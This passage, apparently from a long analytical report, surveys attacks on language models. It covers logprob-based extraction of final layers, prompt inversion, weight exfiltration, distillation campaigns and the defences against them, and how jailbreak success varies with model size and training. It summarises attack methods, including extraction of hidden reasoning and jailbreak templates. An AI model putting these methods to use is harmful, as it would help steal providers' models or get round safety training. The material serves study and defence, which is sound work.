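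OpenAI and Google both changed their APIs before publication to block the attack or make it more expensive. Removing logit bias would stop it, but customers use that setting to ban words or force an answer into a fixed format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses. A provider could also refuse requests that combine logit bias with logprobs, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. Without logprobs, the attacker has to adjust the biases until the model's output switches from one token to another, and the best version of this needs 3.7 requests per logit instead of a quarter of one. Providers could also disguise a model's width by adding random dimensions to the last layer, which the researchers did to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 wide.

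### Two per cent of a model

The last layer of LLaMA 7B has 4,096 × 32,000 ≈ 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. LLaMA 65B is twice as wide, so its last layer has 262 million weights, but that is only about 0.4% of the total. The share falls because doubling the width doubles the number of weights in the last layer but roughly quadruples the number in each inner layer, and larger models usually have more inner layers.

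Yao and colleagues can therefore point out that almost everything stayed secret. Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to recover a second layer, because everything before the last layer is nonlinear, and they say that learning the last layer has no immediate practical consequences. They never expected to steal an entire commercial model bit for bit. The attack also relied on two convenience features that a provider can withdraw.

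But the three reasons in Finding V don't explain what happened well. LLaMA 65B has nearly ten times as many parameters as LLaMA 7B, yet extracting its last layer takes only about twice as many logits, because that number depends on the model's width and vocabulary and hardly at all on its total size. Keeping the architecture secret didn't help, since the attack revealed the width, which was one of the secrets. An output filter would have had nothing to block, because the replies were only a few meaningless tokens. The attack succeeded because it aimed to recover less than the full weights, the adjustment that Yao and colleagues had themselves recommended.

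### The same leak, read as a feature

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found the same weakness in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. They had not agreed with OpenAI to withhold the width of gpt-3.5-turbo, so they published a guess. In February 2024 they collected nearly 6,000 full outputs for under $1,000, and the singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers traditionally choose powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the estimate.

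Most known models of that width have about 7 billion parameters, so they thought gpt-3.5-turbo probably did too. This estimate is less certain than the width, because a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, could have a much higher total.

Unlike Carlini and colleagues, Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers needn't change their APIs. A customer who has mapped a model's possible outputs can later tell whether the provider has quietly changed the model, or whether a company is reselling someone else's. Finlayson and colleagues thought this accountability was worth more than the lost secrecy. They also noted that a competitor can't use the width to improve its own model. That seems right, but it is less reassuring about the logprobs, which also expose other things.

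### Squeezing out the rest of the layer

In 2025 the same group studied how much of the remaining ambiguity in the last layer an outsider could resolve. Before the last layer, most models rescale the hidden state to a fixed length, which places every hidden state on a sphere in h dimensions. The last layer then stretches the sphere into an ellipse. Anyone who works out the exact shape of the ellipse learns how the layer stretches the hidden states, and only a rotation of those states remains unknown.

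Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025), in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*, did this for a model with a million parameters and a width of 64. Larger models are much harder. For a model of width h, finding the width takes about h outputs, while fixing the ellipse takes h(h+3)/2, which is 8.4 million for a width of 4,096. Because each output needs about h logprobs, the total cost grows with the cube of the width. At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, the queries would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002, $150,000 for gpt-3.5-turbo, and $16 million for a model with 70 billion parameters priced like GPT-4 Turbo.

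The attacker then has to fit the ellipse, which would only slightly improve the copy of one layer. The computing time grows with the sixth power of the width, so doubling the width multiplies it by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed ellipses of up to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated to a typical 70-billion-parameter model, which gave thousands of years. They warn against taking the extrapolation too seriously, and they can't rule out a faster method. Still, this is the best support for Yao and colleagues' argument from size, because the attack works on a small model and a calculable increase in computing time makes it infeasible on a large one.

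*Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, October 2026) addresses a different gap, which is that logprobs don't reveal the single constant shared by all the logits. This constant had seemed impossible to recover because it has no effect on the probabilities. But computers round when they add, and in the 32-bit format that many systems use, representable numbers are twice as far apart just above 32 as just below it. For example, one model might give a pair of tokens logits of 30 and 28, while another gives them 29.875 and 27.875. Their probabilities are identical, but when suitable biases are added, one pair rounds to a tie at 32 and the other rounds to two different values, so the two models can choose different tokens.

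Chen and Gong used this effect to find the exact value of a logit from at most 52 token choices, given a known range for the scores, without seeing any logprobs. They then extracted the complete last layer of a model with 260,000 parameters, again up to a linear transformation. That layer has 512 × 64 = 32,768 weights, about an eighth of the model. The extraction took about 1.4 million token choices, of which the new method used less than 2%. Nearly all the rest went to measuring the gaps between logits, which earlier methods could already do. At the same rate, a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000 would need around 11 billion choices. Other methods need fewer choices for that part, but Chen and Gong leave the extension to larger vocabularies open.

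The researchers ran every test on their own servers with widely used serving software, but conditions on a commercial service are less controlled. The method needs the same logits each time the attacker repeats a prompt, and in their tests, changing how many requests the server processed together altered the logits' last few digits. The weakness is also easy to fix. If the server subtracts the largest logit from all the logits before adding the customer's bias, the shared constant disappears. In a test with 9,216 random biases, this change did not alter any token choice.

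So between 2024 and 2026 the published attacks recovered finer details of the last layer and never got past it.

### What the APIs return now

Finlayson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI was the only major commercial provider still giving access to logprobs, and only for a handful of models through workarounds. OpenAI has narrowed that access further in its newest models. *Using GPT-6*, its 2026 guide for developers, requires customers to remove any request for logprobs when reasoning is switched on. Customers can't switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those models return no logprobs. The smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna can run without reasoning.

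Older models return more logprobs, but inconsistently. In an OpenAI forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, users tested several models in the GPT-5 series with reasoning off. All of them returned the logprob of the chosen token, and GPT-5.1 also returned the top five. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 mostly produced server errors when users asked for two or more. In another thread, *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, a user posted a working request for the top 20 logprobs from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model from April 2025.

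OpenAI's API reference also still lists logit bias, with values from −100 to 100, though an OpenAI help page limits the setting to models that support it. As long as a model accepts these biases, hiding its logprobs makes extraction harder but does not rule it out.

Reasoning models are probably harder targets for another reason. They write a long hidden passage before answering, and if that passage changes between requests, so do the logits the attacker is trying to measure. OpenAI also removes the temperature setting when reasoning is on, so customers can't force the model to pick its most likely token, as Chen and Gong's method requires. OpenAI may have had other motives for these restrictions, but they still make extraction harder.

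### What else logprobs give away

Limiting logprobs helps protect hidden system prompts as well as the last layer, because logprobs can reveal both. Every word of a prompt slightly shifts the probabilities of every later token. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions*, Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) trained a second model to reconstruct the prompt from these shifts. Because the logits are redundant, an attacker needs only about as many logprobs per token as the model's width, which they estimate at 4,600 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, instead of one for each of the 100,277 tokens in its vocabulary.

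The method recovered 60% of hidden coding prompts word for word from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, compared with 17% for the best earlier method. It recovered only 13% of general conversation prompts. The rates were lower for Llama 3, at 22% for coding and 5% for conversation, and Nazir and colleagues suspect this is because Llama 3 had more thorough safety training.

Asking the model to repeat its instructions takes fewer resources than the logprob method and sometimes works better. Against the basic version of Llama 2, which was not trained as a chat assistant, the best of a set of such requests recovered 62% of the coding prompts exactly, compared with 48% for the logprob method. The same approach recovered none of the coding prompts from Llama 2 Chat.

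These models were all open, so their logprobs were free. Training the second model used 2 million example prompts and up to about 32 steps of output for each. Even 16 steps per prompt from GPT-3.5 Turbo would require buying about 150 billion logprobs. Nazir and colleagues propose a way to adapt a trained inverter to a new model without further training, which would avoid most of that cost if it works well on closed models.

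A provider that returns even a short list of logprobs can reveal more than the most likely next words. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the 20 highest logits were enough to predict many details of an input that the user had not asked about. The predictions were less accurate than with fuller data, but they were better than chance even with only 100 training examples.

### Taking the file instead

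All the attacks so far work through the model's public interface. Someone with access to the hardware has better options. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier work in which an attacker on the same server as a model could recover the sizes of all its hidden layers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* singles out models on phones and other local devices, which the attacker may physically possess. The best option for an attacker is to copy the file that holds the weights, which gives them every layer exactly and requires no mathematics.

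Size does matter here, as transfer time. A model with a trillion parameters at two bytes each fills 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

| Parameters | File size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 1 megabit per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 gigabytes | 1.9 minutes | 1.3 days |
| 70 billion | 140 gigabytes | 19 minutes | 13 days |
| 1 trillion | 2 terabytes | 4.4 hours | 185 days |

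Size alone does very little to protect a model from theft, but it makes a cap on outgoing traffic effective. A thief could copy the largest of these models overnight on an ordinary fast connection. With a cap of one megabit per second, the same theft would take six months, which gives the defender much more time to notice it.

Developers have adopted the idea of limiting outgoing bandwidth. When Anthropic announced stronger security for its models in May 2025, in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, it said such limits use the size of the weights to the defender's advantage. It called its version preliminary and aimed to lower the limits until an intruder would have great difficulty removing a model before being detected, even from badly compromised systems. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, catalogues 38 distinct ways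 to attack the weights. Its recommendations include keeping all copies on a small number of monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and hardening the interfaces through which weights could leave.

A thief can reduce the cap's effect by compressing the weights to 4 bits each, which loses some quality but cuts the time needed from 185 days to 46. The provider also has to send answers to its customers. If its servers send a million tokens a second at four bytes each, a thief who could hide the file in that stream of 4 megabytes a second would need less than six days. The cap therefore works best on the individual machines that hold the weights, with only text allowed out. It can't stop an employee with physical access from copying the weights, since 2 terabytes fit on a drive the size of a matchbox.

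## Can a model's abilities be copied without its weights?

A competitor doesn't need the exact weights if it can get a model that does the same work. A distillation attack aims at this by training a second model, the student, on the original's answers. In the notation of *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models*, an attacker with N questions looks for the student

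$$M' = \arg\min_{M' \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(M'(x_i),\, M(x_i)\big)$$

Here M(xᵢ) is the original's answer to question xᵢ, H is the set of models the attacker could train, and L measures how far the student's answer is from the original's. In the simplest version, L is the sum of the student's negative logprobs for the tokens the original generated, so training makes those tokens more likely. The attacker needs only the original's text, not its logits or architecture.

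Distillation is also an ordinary technique, which AI companies use to make small, cheap versions of their own models.

A copy can succeed by matching the original's ability to solve problems or by agreeing with its answers, including the wrong ones. A rival company mostly wants ability, while agreement matters more to someone who wants a stand-in for practising attacks.

### What a copy costs

Suppose the attacker buys B answers of L tokens each, at p dollars per token, and trains a student with N parameters on them once. Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running a model, or 6N operations. If one operation costs c dollars, the bill is roughly

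$$BL\,(p + 6Nc)$$

One million answers of 2,000 tokens each total 2 billion tokens, which cost $20,000 at an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens. Training a 70-billion-parameter student model on them takes 8.4 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 2,300 hours on a chip that sustains 100 trillion operations a second. At $3 an hour, the training adds about $7,000.

The formula doesn't include the original model's parameter count. Size matters indirectly, because providers tend to charge more for larger models, but even a tenfold price would raise this bill to only $207,000. Training is cheap because the attacker can start from an open-weight model whose developer has already paid for most of its abilities.

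The number of answers an attacker needs depends on what they want to copy. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (AsiaOne, 2026) is a Reuters report based on a review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one of the papers, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used only about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's reasoning model o1. They had another OpenAI model translate the answers, then trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting 10,750 examples. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal is that the answer to one expensive query can be used repeatedly.

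A student model also performs better when it is trained on better answers, and the most valuable part of a model's output is often the reasoning it writes before the answer. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, by the Chinese journalist 许 (Xu), reports that Anthropic trained one student on the full reasoning of its model Claude Opus 4.8 and another on summaries of that reasoning. The first scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, and the second scored 71.8%.

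### Six attacks on equal terms

Papers on extraction are hard to compare because each uses its own models, questions and budget. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, ran six attacks under matched conditions. The original was Meta's Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, and every student started as Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The attacker saw only text. Liu and colleagues measured ability as average accuracy on six public tests of knowledge, common sense and arithmetic. They measured agreement by comparing the two models' answers to 3,000 other prompts using BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning. On their rescaled version, unrelated texts score about 0 and identical ones 1.

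| Attack | What the student learns from | Accuracy after 1,000 queries | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | The original's answers | 61.1% | 0.337 |
| SODA | Pairs of answers, with the original's marked as better than the student's | 61.1% | 0.338 |
| Model Leeching | The original's answers, cut down to the result | 61.1% | 0.073 |
| QEDKS | Answers to questions that the attack generates from three starting questions | 59.1% | 0.349 |
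| LoRD | The original's answers and the student's own attempts, compared repeatedly | 57.4% | 0.289 |
| GAD | A second network that tries to tell the student from the original | 55.8% | 0.148 |

The simplest method, SeqKD, did as well as any of the more elaborate ones. Model Leeching's student solved as many problems as SeqKD's, though its outputs were very little like the original model's, so a student can gain ability without much agreement with the original.

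More queries didn't help much. SeqKD's student scored 60.7% after 100 queries and 60.5% after 10,000. At the largest budget, its agreement fell to 0.139, and 46% of the four-token sequences in its answers were repeats, up from 12%. Only SODA's accuracy rose with each increase in budget, from 60.9% to 61.4%.

The benchmark by Liu and colleagues does not show that 100 queries are enough to copy a model. It gives no score for the student before training, and a student that does equally well after 100 answers and after 10,000 probably had most of its ability at the start. Liu and colleagues also used the same settings for the trainable part of the student for every number of queries, whereas a company would adjust them when the output became repetitive. The benchmark is good evidence about cheap, untuned attempts, but weak evidence about what a company could do with millions of answers.

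The choice of student model seems to matter a great deal. In a second set of experiments, Liu and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model as the original and a 7-billion-parameter one, not yet trained to follow instructions, as the student. After 1,000 queries, SeqKD's agreement was −0.019, no better than for unrelated texts. The original model had also changed from the first set, so the student may not be the only reason for the different result.

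### Ten defences, and answers rewritten before training

Liu and colleagues used the Qwen models to test ten defences. Three alter the original model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. They worked best against QEDKS, where the student model's accuracy fell from 63.3% to 59.8%. In the other eight combinations of attack and defence, accuracy fell by at most 1.1 points or, in two cases, rose slightly.

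Another three look for suspicious queries. Two flagged every batch of QEDKS queries, which come from templates and follow-up questions. Against SeqKD, whose queries came mostly from real users' conversations, one flagged no batches and the other flagged 5%. Neither raised a false alarm, but Liu and colleagues tested only four batches of innocent queries.

Three more defences are watermarks. The provider uses a secret key to nudge the model's choice of words, hoping that a student trained on the text will inherit a pattern that the provider can detect later. The results were poor. With QEDKS, the detector for the Radioactivity watermark gave almost the same result whether or not the student had been trained on watermarked answers. The p-value, the probability of a pattern at least that strong arising by chance, was 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ for the student trained on watermarked answers and 2.6 × 10⁻⁸ for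 a student trained on answers without the watermark. Both values are so low that a provider relying on this test would have wrongly concluded that the second student had also been trained on watermarked answers.

The tenth defence, DuFFin, asks a suspect model 508 multiple-choice questions and counts how often its answers agree with the original's. The three copies agreed with the original on 25%, 25% and 47% of the questions, while four models that were not copies agreed on 28% to 71%. The 71% came from a Qwen model, which has the same developer as the original, but the scores separated copies from other models poorly even without it.

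An attacker can also rewrite the answers before training to try to erase a watermark. Liu and colleagues tested this with the Llama models, either paraphrasing the answers with a program or translating them into French and back. With Radioactivity, the student's accuracy fell from 58.1% to 56.1% after paraphrasing and to 48.6% after translation. Agreement fell from 0.377 to 0.173 and 0.088, respectively. The detector's evidence weakened, but its p-value was already 0.31 before any rewriting, so there was hardly any signal to erase. The experiment therefore can't show whether rewriting defeats a watermark that works, though it does show that careless rewriting damages the copy.

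### The campaigns that companies reported

If the companies' reports are right, real campaigns are far larger than these experiments. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
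|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning; grading of answers; inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Reasoning by agents, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |

Anthropic doesn't sell access in China. It said the companies went through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with other customers' requests. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer step by step, which is useful training material. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

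Anthropic based its accusations on IP addresses, payment patterns and request metadata. In Moonshot's case, the metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. Outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also had a stake in the conclusion, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and used the same post to argue for them.

OpenAI and Google made similar complaints that month. OpenAI also blamed China-based firms, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (April 2026). Google described an attack of 100,000 queries on its Gemini model, according to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. That is less than a hundredth of the number Anthropic attributed to MiniMax alone.

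### Washington's response and Beijing's reply

On April 23, 2026, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, issued a memo accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of copying American models on an industrial scale. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reported that the White House planned to share information about the attempts with AI companies and help them coordinate. In July, American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu. An American official told Reuters that the Chinese side said it was open to acting against intellectual property theft but promised nothing concrete.

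On September 8, the NSA, CISA and FBI published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), an advisory that added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the three companies Anthropic had named. The agencies said the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. They advised American companies to watch for unusual traffic, subtly alter their answers to suspected copiers, and share what they learn with each other.

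In the advisory, the agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek copied between late 2024 and mid-2025, but OpenAI and Anthropic released those models in August and September 2025. This inconsistency doesn't refute the main accusation, but it is a reason not to rely on the advisory's details.

China's commerce ministry replied the next day. Chen and Li (2026) reported in the state-run Global Times article *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* that a spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. In July it had said that many American companies had trained on the output of Chinese models.

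The legal position is also unsettled. Distillation is not illegal, Reuters noted, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not put the accused companies on the Entity List, its export blacklist, and the executive branch had no comprehensive policy on distillation. The strongest measure since then, which applies from November 19, requires suppliers to have a licence to give Chinese companies large amounts of computing power from advanced American chips in overseas data centres.

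### How much does copying contribute?

The three agencies called distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' development. An American official told Reuters that it was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and said it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

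The American side has not been entirely consistent. According to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026), Kratsios wrote in his April memo that the copies don't reproduce the originals' full capabilities. They only come close enough to be sold at a lower price.

Neither "core" nor "one factor" is obviously wrong, and the disagreement may be partly about what to count. If each of the 16 million exchanges Anthropic reported had produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be 16 billion. Developers train a large model on trillions of tokens before they teach it to reason or use tools, so copied answers would be a tiny share of the data. They could still matter a great deal in the last stages of training, where a few thousand good examples can change a model's behaviour.

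We can better judge how much a company depends on another model's answers when it can get fewer of them. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on November 26 that Z.AI had missed its schedule for GLM-5.5, a model with roughly 3 trillion parameters. One unnamed source partly blamed better safeguards against distillation, which suggests that Z.AI depended to some extent on answers from American models. But the same week, the company released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model a quarter the size of GLM-5.5, and said a new design let it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. If that is true, Z.AI can also progress by other means.

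### Hiding the reasoning

Since full reasoning is the best material for teaching another model, providers now hide it or show only a summary. Attackers then try to get the model to repeat the hidden reasoning. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's own tests, such attempts succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI's system drops the hidden reasoning from a conversation if the customer edits an earlier message. It also checks for leaked reasoning in the text that a model sends to outside tools.

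Anthropic uses similar methods. New API accounts can't edit the history of a conversation with its latest large models, and older models can't read the reasoning of newer ones. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that the data harvested had fallen by 90 to 99 percent. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) specifies that this figure refers to reasoning tokens. The figure also can't account for copying that Anthropic hasn't detected.

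Reasoning tokens may be the wrong thing to count. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers usually test a defence straight after the student model has trained on the copied answers. A real attacker would probably continue with reinforcement learning, which rewards the student for solving problems. With this extra step, training on data easily available from current APIs improved the student's reasoning as much as training on the full hidden reasoning did. The paper concludes that a defence is probably ineffective if it reveals enough to reconstruct the reasoning approximately.

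This conflicts with OpenAI's experiments, in which student models trained on exact reasoning still outperformed those trained on summaries after some reinforcement learning. Both results could be correct, because OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning and tested coding and security work. If reinforcement learning does close the gap, hiding the reasoning still forces the attacker to use more computing power, which would hinder attackers most where chips are scarce.

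These measures also cause problems for honest customers. O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning tokens and need to see them, because the reasoning often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. Anthropic warns on a help page that software that rewrites earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it, may need changes.

### When every single answer is harmless

A filter for dangerous content does little against distillation, because the prompts and answers can be harmless. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that tells Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning. Any customer might send it. The prompt becomes suspicious only when tens of thousands of variations arrive from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

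A filter can still help if it looks for something else, such as leaked reasoning, which has a recognisable form. Anthropic's classifiers block attempts to extract it, including requests to translate earlier reasoning into another language. 许 reports that Anthropic puts their false alarm rate below 0.1%, which could still mean up to 1,000 wrongly blocked requests per million. An ordinary good answer has no such form, and what makes it useful to customers also makes it useful to someone copying the model.

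For those answers, the provider has to judge the account or the traffic. The accounts in Anthropic's February report averaged about 700 exchanges each, which is not many for a busy programmer. Anthropic therefore looks for coordination between accounts, and has tightened its checks on the education, research and start-up programmes that fraudsters used most. By October it had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of an attack. It said this meant turning away trillions of tokens of paid traffic, so a provider that needs the revenue has a reason not to ban such accounts.

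A provider that suspects copying can answer with a weaker model instead of closing the account. When a request to Claude Fable looks like distillation, Anthropic passes it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and tells the user, according to a passage quoted in *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*. The agencies' advice to alter answers subtly is riskier, because a customer flagged by mistake would get worse answers without knowing it. Altered answers also rarely did much harm to a student model in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

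None of these checks works on answers that have already left the service. Copiers can buy stored conversations from third parties, and Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers this harder to stop than direct querying. The provider then sees only the original customer, whose requests may have been genuine.

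## Are larger models harder to fool?

A model's size has little effect on the cost of copying its abilities, but it could affect the cost of tricking it. Calling larger models harder to fool may mean that these models withstand more attempts, or that each attempt costs more. If an attacker needs n attempts at a cost of c each, the total cost, or work factor, is nc, but only n measures how well the model resists.

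For an attacker who runs the model themselves, c grows with the number of parameters. An attacker who uses a chat service pays only the provider's price, so a larger model protects against them mainly by raising n.

### Twenty times the computation

Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Greedy Coordinate Gradient, a gradient search that needs access to the target model's weights, with two attacks that use less compute. In the rewriting attack, a second language model rephrases the request based on the target's answer. The template attack picks templates at random, regardless of which earlier attempts failed.

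They ran these attacks on ten open models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, with 200 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public test set. Each attack had up to ten steps, and the target gave one answer per step. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged whether the answer was harmful. For each run, they estimated the compute used by every model, including the judge, as 2 × parameters × tokens.

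The table shows how many trillions of operations each attack needed to reach a 50% success rate against three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The success rate after ten steps is in brackets.

| Parameters | Gradient search | Rewriting | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| 3 billion | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
| 7 billion | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

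Gradient search took 20 times as much computation on the largest model as on the smallest. But the largest model has 14 times as many parameters, so each run of it takes about 14 times as much computation. The search therefore needed only about 1.4 times as many steps (20/14).

This slightly understates the resistance, because the judge uses the same compute whatever the target, so the compute for a whole step rises less than fourteenfold. Another calculation gives an upper limit on the resistance. With 100-token inputs, one gradient step on the 7-billion-parameter model takes about 183 trillion operations, not counting the judge, so 399.7 trillion operations are enough for little more than two steps. The smallest model needed at least one step, so the number of steps, n, roughly doubled at most, and most of the twentyfold rise came from the compute per step, c.

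Size gave some protection, since the success rate after ten steps fell from 99% to 73% as models grew. But ten steps is very few for this kind of search, and an attacker who ran more would probably do better.

The figures for templates are also misleading. They rose only 2.8 times, mostly because they include the judge's operations. An answer of 250 tokens from the smallest model takes 0.25 trillion operations, so even ten answers would account for less than a third of the 8.2 trillion. An attacker who reads the answers himself doesn't need the judge. The success rates are more informative, and they barely fell, from 99% to 94%.

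Training made much more difference than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues also tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. Templates succeeded within ten steps on every request to the untuned version. The success rate fell to 50% after the first stage of fine-tuning, then rose to 67% after the second and 90% after the third, although the model's size stayed the same.

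Even training aimed at safety had mixed results. Rewriting attacks succeeded 75% of the time against a safety-trained version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 98% against the ordinary version. But gradient search succeeded more often against the safety-trained version, at 67% compared with 36%, perhaps because the safety training had used attacks written in natural language.

### Size alone, and size with training

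In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested a much wider range of sizes. They used ten Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion. Most of their tests involved classification, such as deciding whether an e-mail is spam, because even tiny models can do this and it is clear whether an attack succeeded.

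Among models without safety training, larger ones were harder to fool on some tasks but not on others. When the models judged whether film reviews were positive, gradient search fooled the smallest Pythia model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. When the task was detecting spam, gradient search worked better against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference when the models compared the lengths of two words.

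Howe and colleagues also counted attack steps, which helps to separate n from c. Larger Pythia models took more steps to fool, but Qwen2.5 models of different sizes took a similar number. Attacking a larger Qwen2.5 classifier therefore took more compute almost entirely because the classifier itself took more compute to run.

Size helped most clearly in Howe and colleagues' one test of text generation, where larger Qwen2.5 chat models were consistently better at continuing to refuse when attacked. They think this is because developers had given these models safety training, and larger models learn more from each example.

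They tested that idea with adversarial training, in which the defender repeatedly attacks the model and trains it to give the right answer to the altered texts. Each round added 200 newly attacked examples. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds. Larger models needed fewer rounds to become equally resistant, but they needed more computation in total because each round took more.

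The protection also depended on where the attacker put the added characters. The models were trained against strings at the end of a text. When the attacker instead inserted the string 90% of the way through, larger models kept most of their resistance, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. Training gave no model reliable protection against strings at the beginning.

Howe and colleagues then asked how much more an attacker must spend when the defender spends more on training. On a logarithmic scale the relationship was roughly a straight line, which means

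$$A = kD^s$$

where D is the computation spent on adversarial training, A is the computation an attacker needs for a fixed success rate, and k and s depend on the model. For every size they studied, s was below 1. If s were 0.5, for example, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. Attackers therefore gain as both sides' budgets grow.

Larger models shifted the line in the defender's favour, and Howe and colleagues suggest that attacking could eventually take more compute than defending if this continued. That is a long extrapolation from classifiers with at most 12 billion parameters. We also can't tell from the slope which side uses more compute in total, since a provider trains a model once, whereas the gradient search in the study had to start again for each text.

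### From half a billion to 671 billion parameters

Experiments with larger models have found bigger differences, but the results are harder to interpret. In *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, Pal (2026) sent 400 harmful requests to each of twelve models, first on their own and then inside published jailbreak templates.

| Model | Parameters | Success, plain request | Success, with template |
|---|---|---|---|
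| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 11.8% | 70.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 7 billion | 8.8% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 72 billion | 1.8% | 12.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.8 billion | 4.8% | 25.4% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 47 billion | 6.0% | 41.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 billion | 1.8% | 12.0% |

Within the Qwen2.5 family, attacks succeeded much less often on larger models, and Llama models showed the same pattern. Across families, size predicted resistance poorly. Phi-3.5-mini resisted attacks better than Mixtral, which has twelve times as many parameters, and DeepSeek-V3 did no better than a Qwen model a ninth of its size.

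The templates helped the attacker by a similar factor at every size, multiplying the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by between 5.7 and 18.1. Small models seemed slightly more sensitive to them, but that gap almost disappeared when Pal assumed that the judge missed 10% of successes and counted 1% of failures as successes. So the large models' advantage was mainly that they refused more plain requests.

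Pal's comparison also mixes model size with differences in how the models were run. Models below 8 billion parameters ran locally in compressed form, while the larger ones ran on commercial services, which used different settings and may have had their own filters. Pal didn't run any model both ways, which would have shown how much this mattered.

Results from other studies are less consistent. *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) found that gradient search became less effective as models grew. Pal cites two contrary results. HarmBench found no link between size and resistance within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters. In models distilled from DeepSeek's, the success rate of gradient search rose from about 33% at 1.5 billion parameters to 55% at 32 billion. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports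 a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success, but with only seven models, this is not statistically significant. In those tests, attacks succeeded against a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model 62.0% of the time, twice as often as against a 3-billion-parameter Llama.

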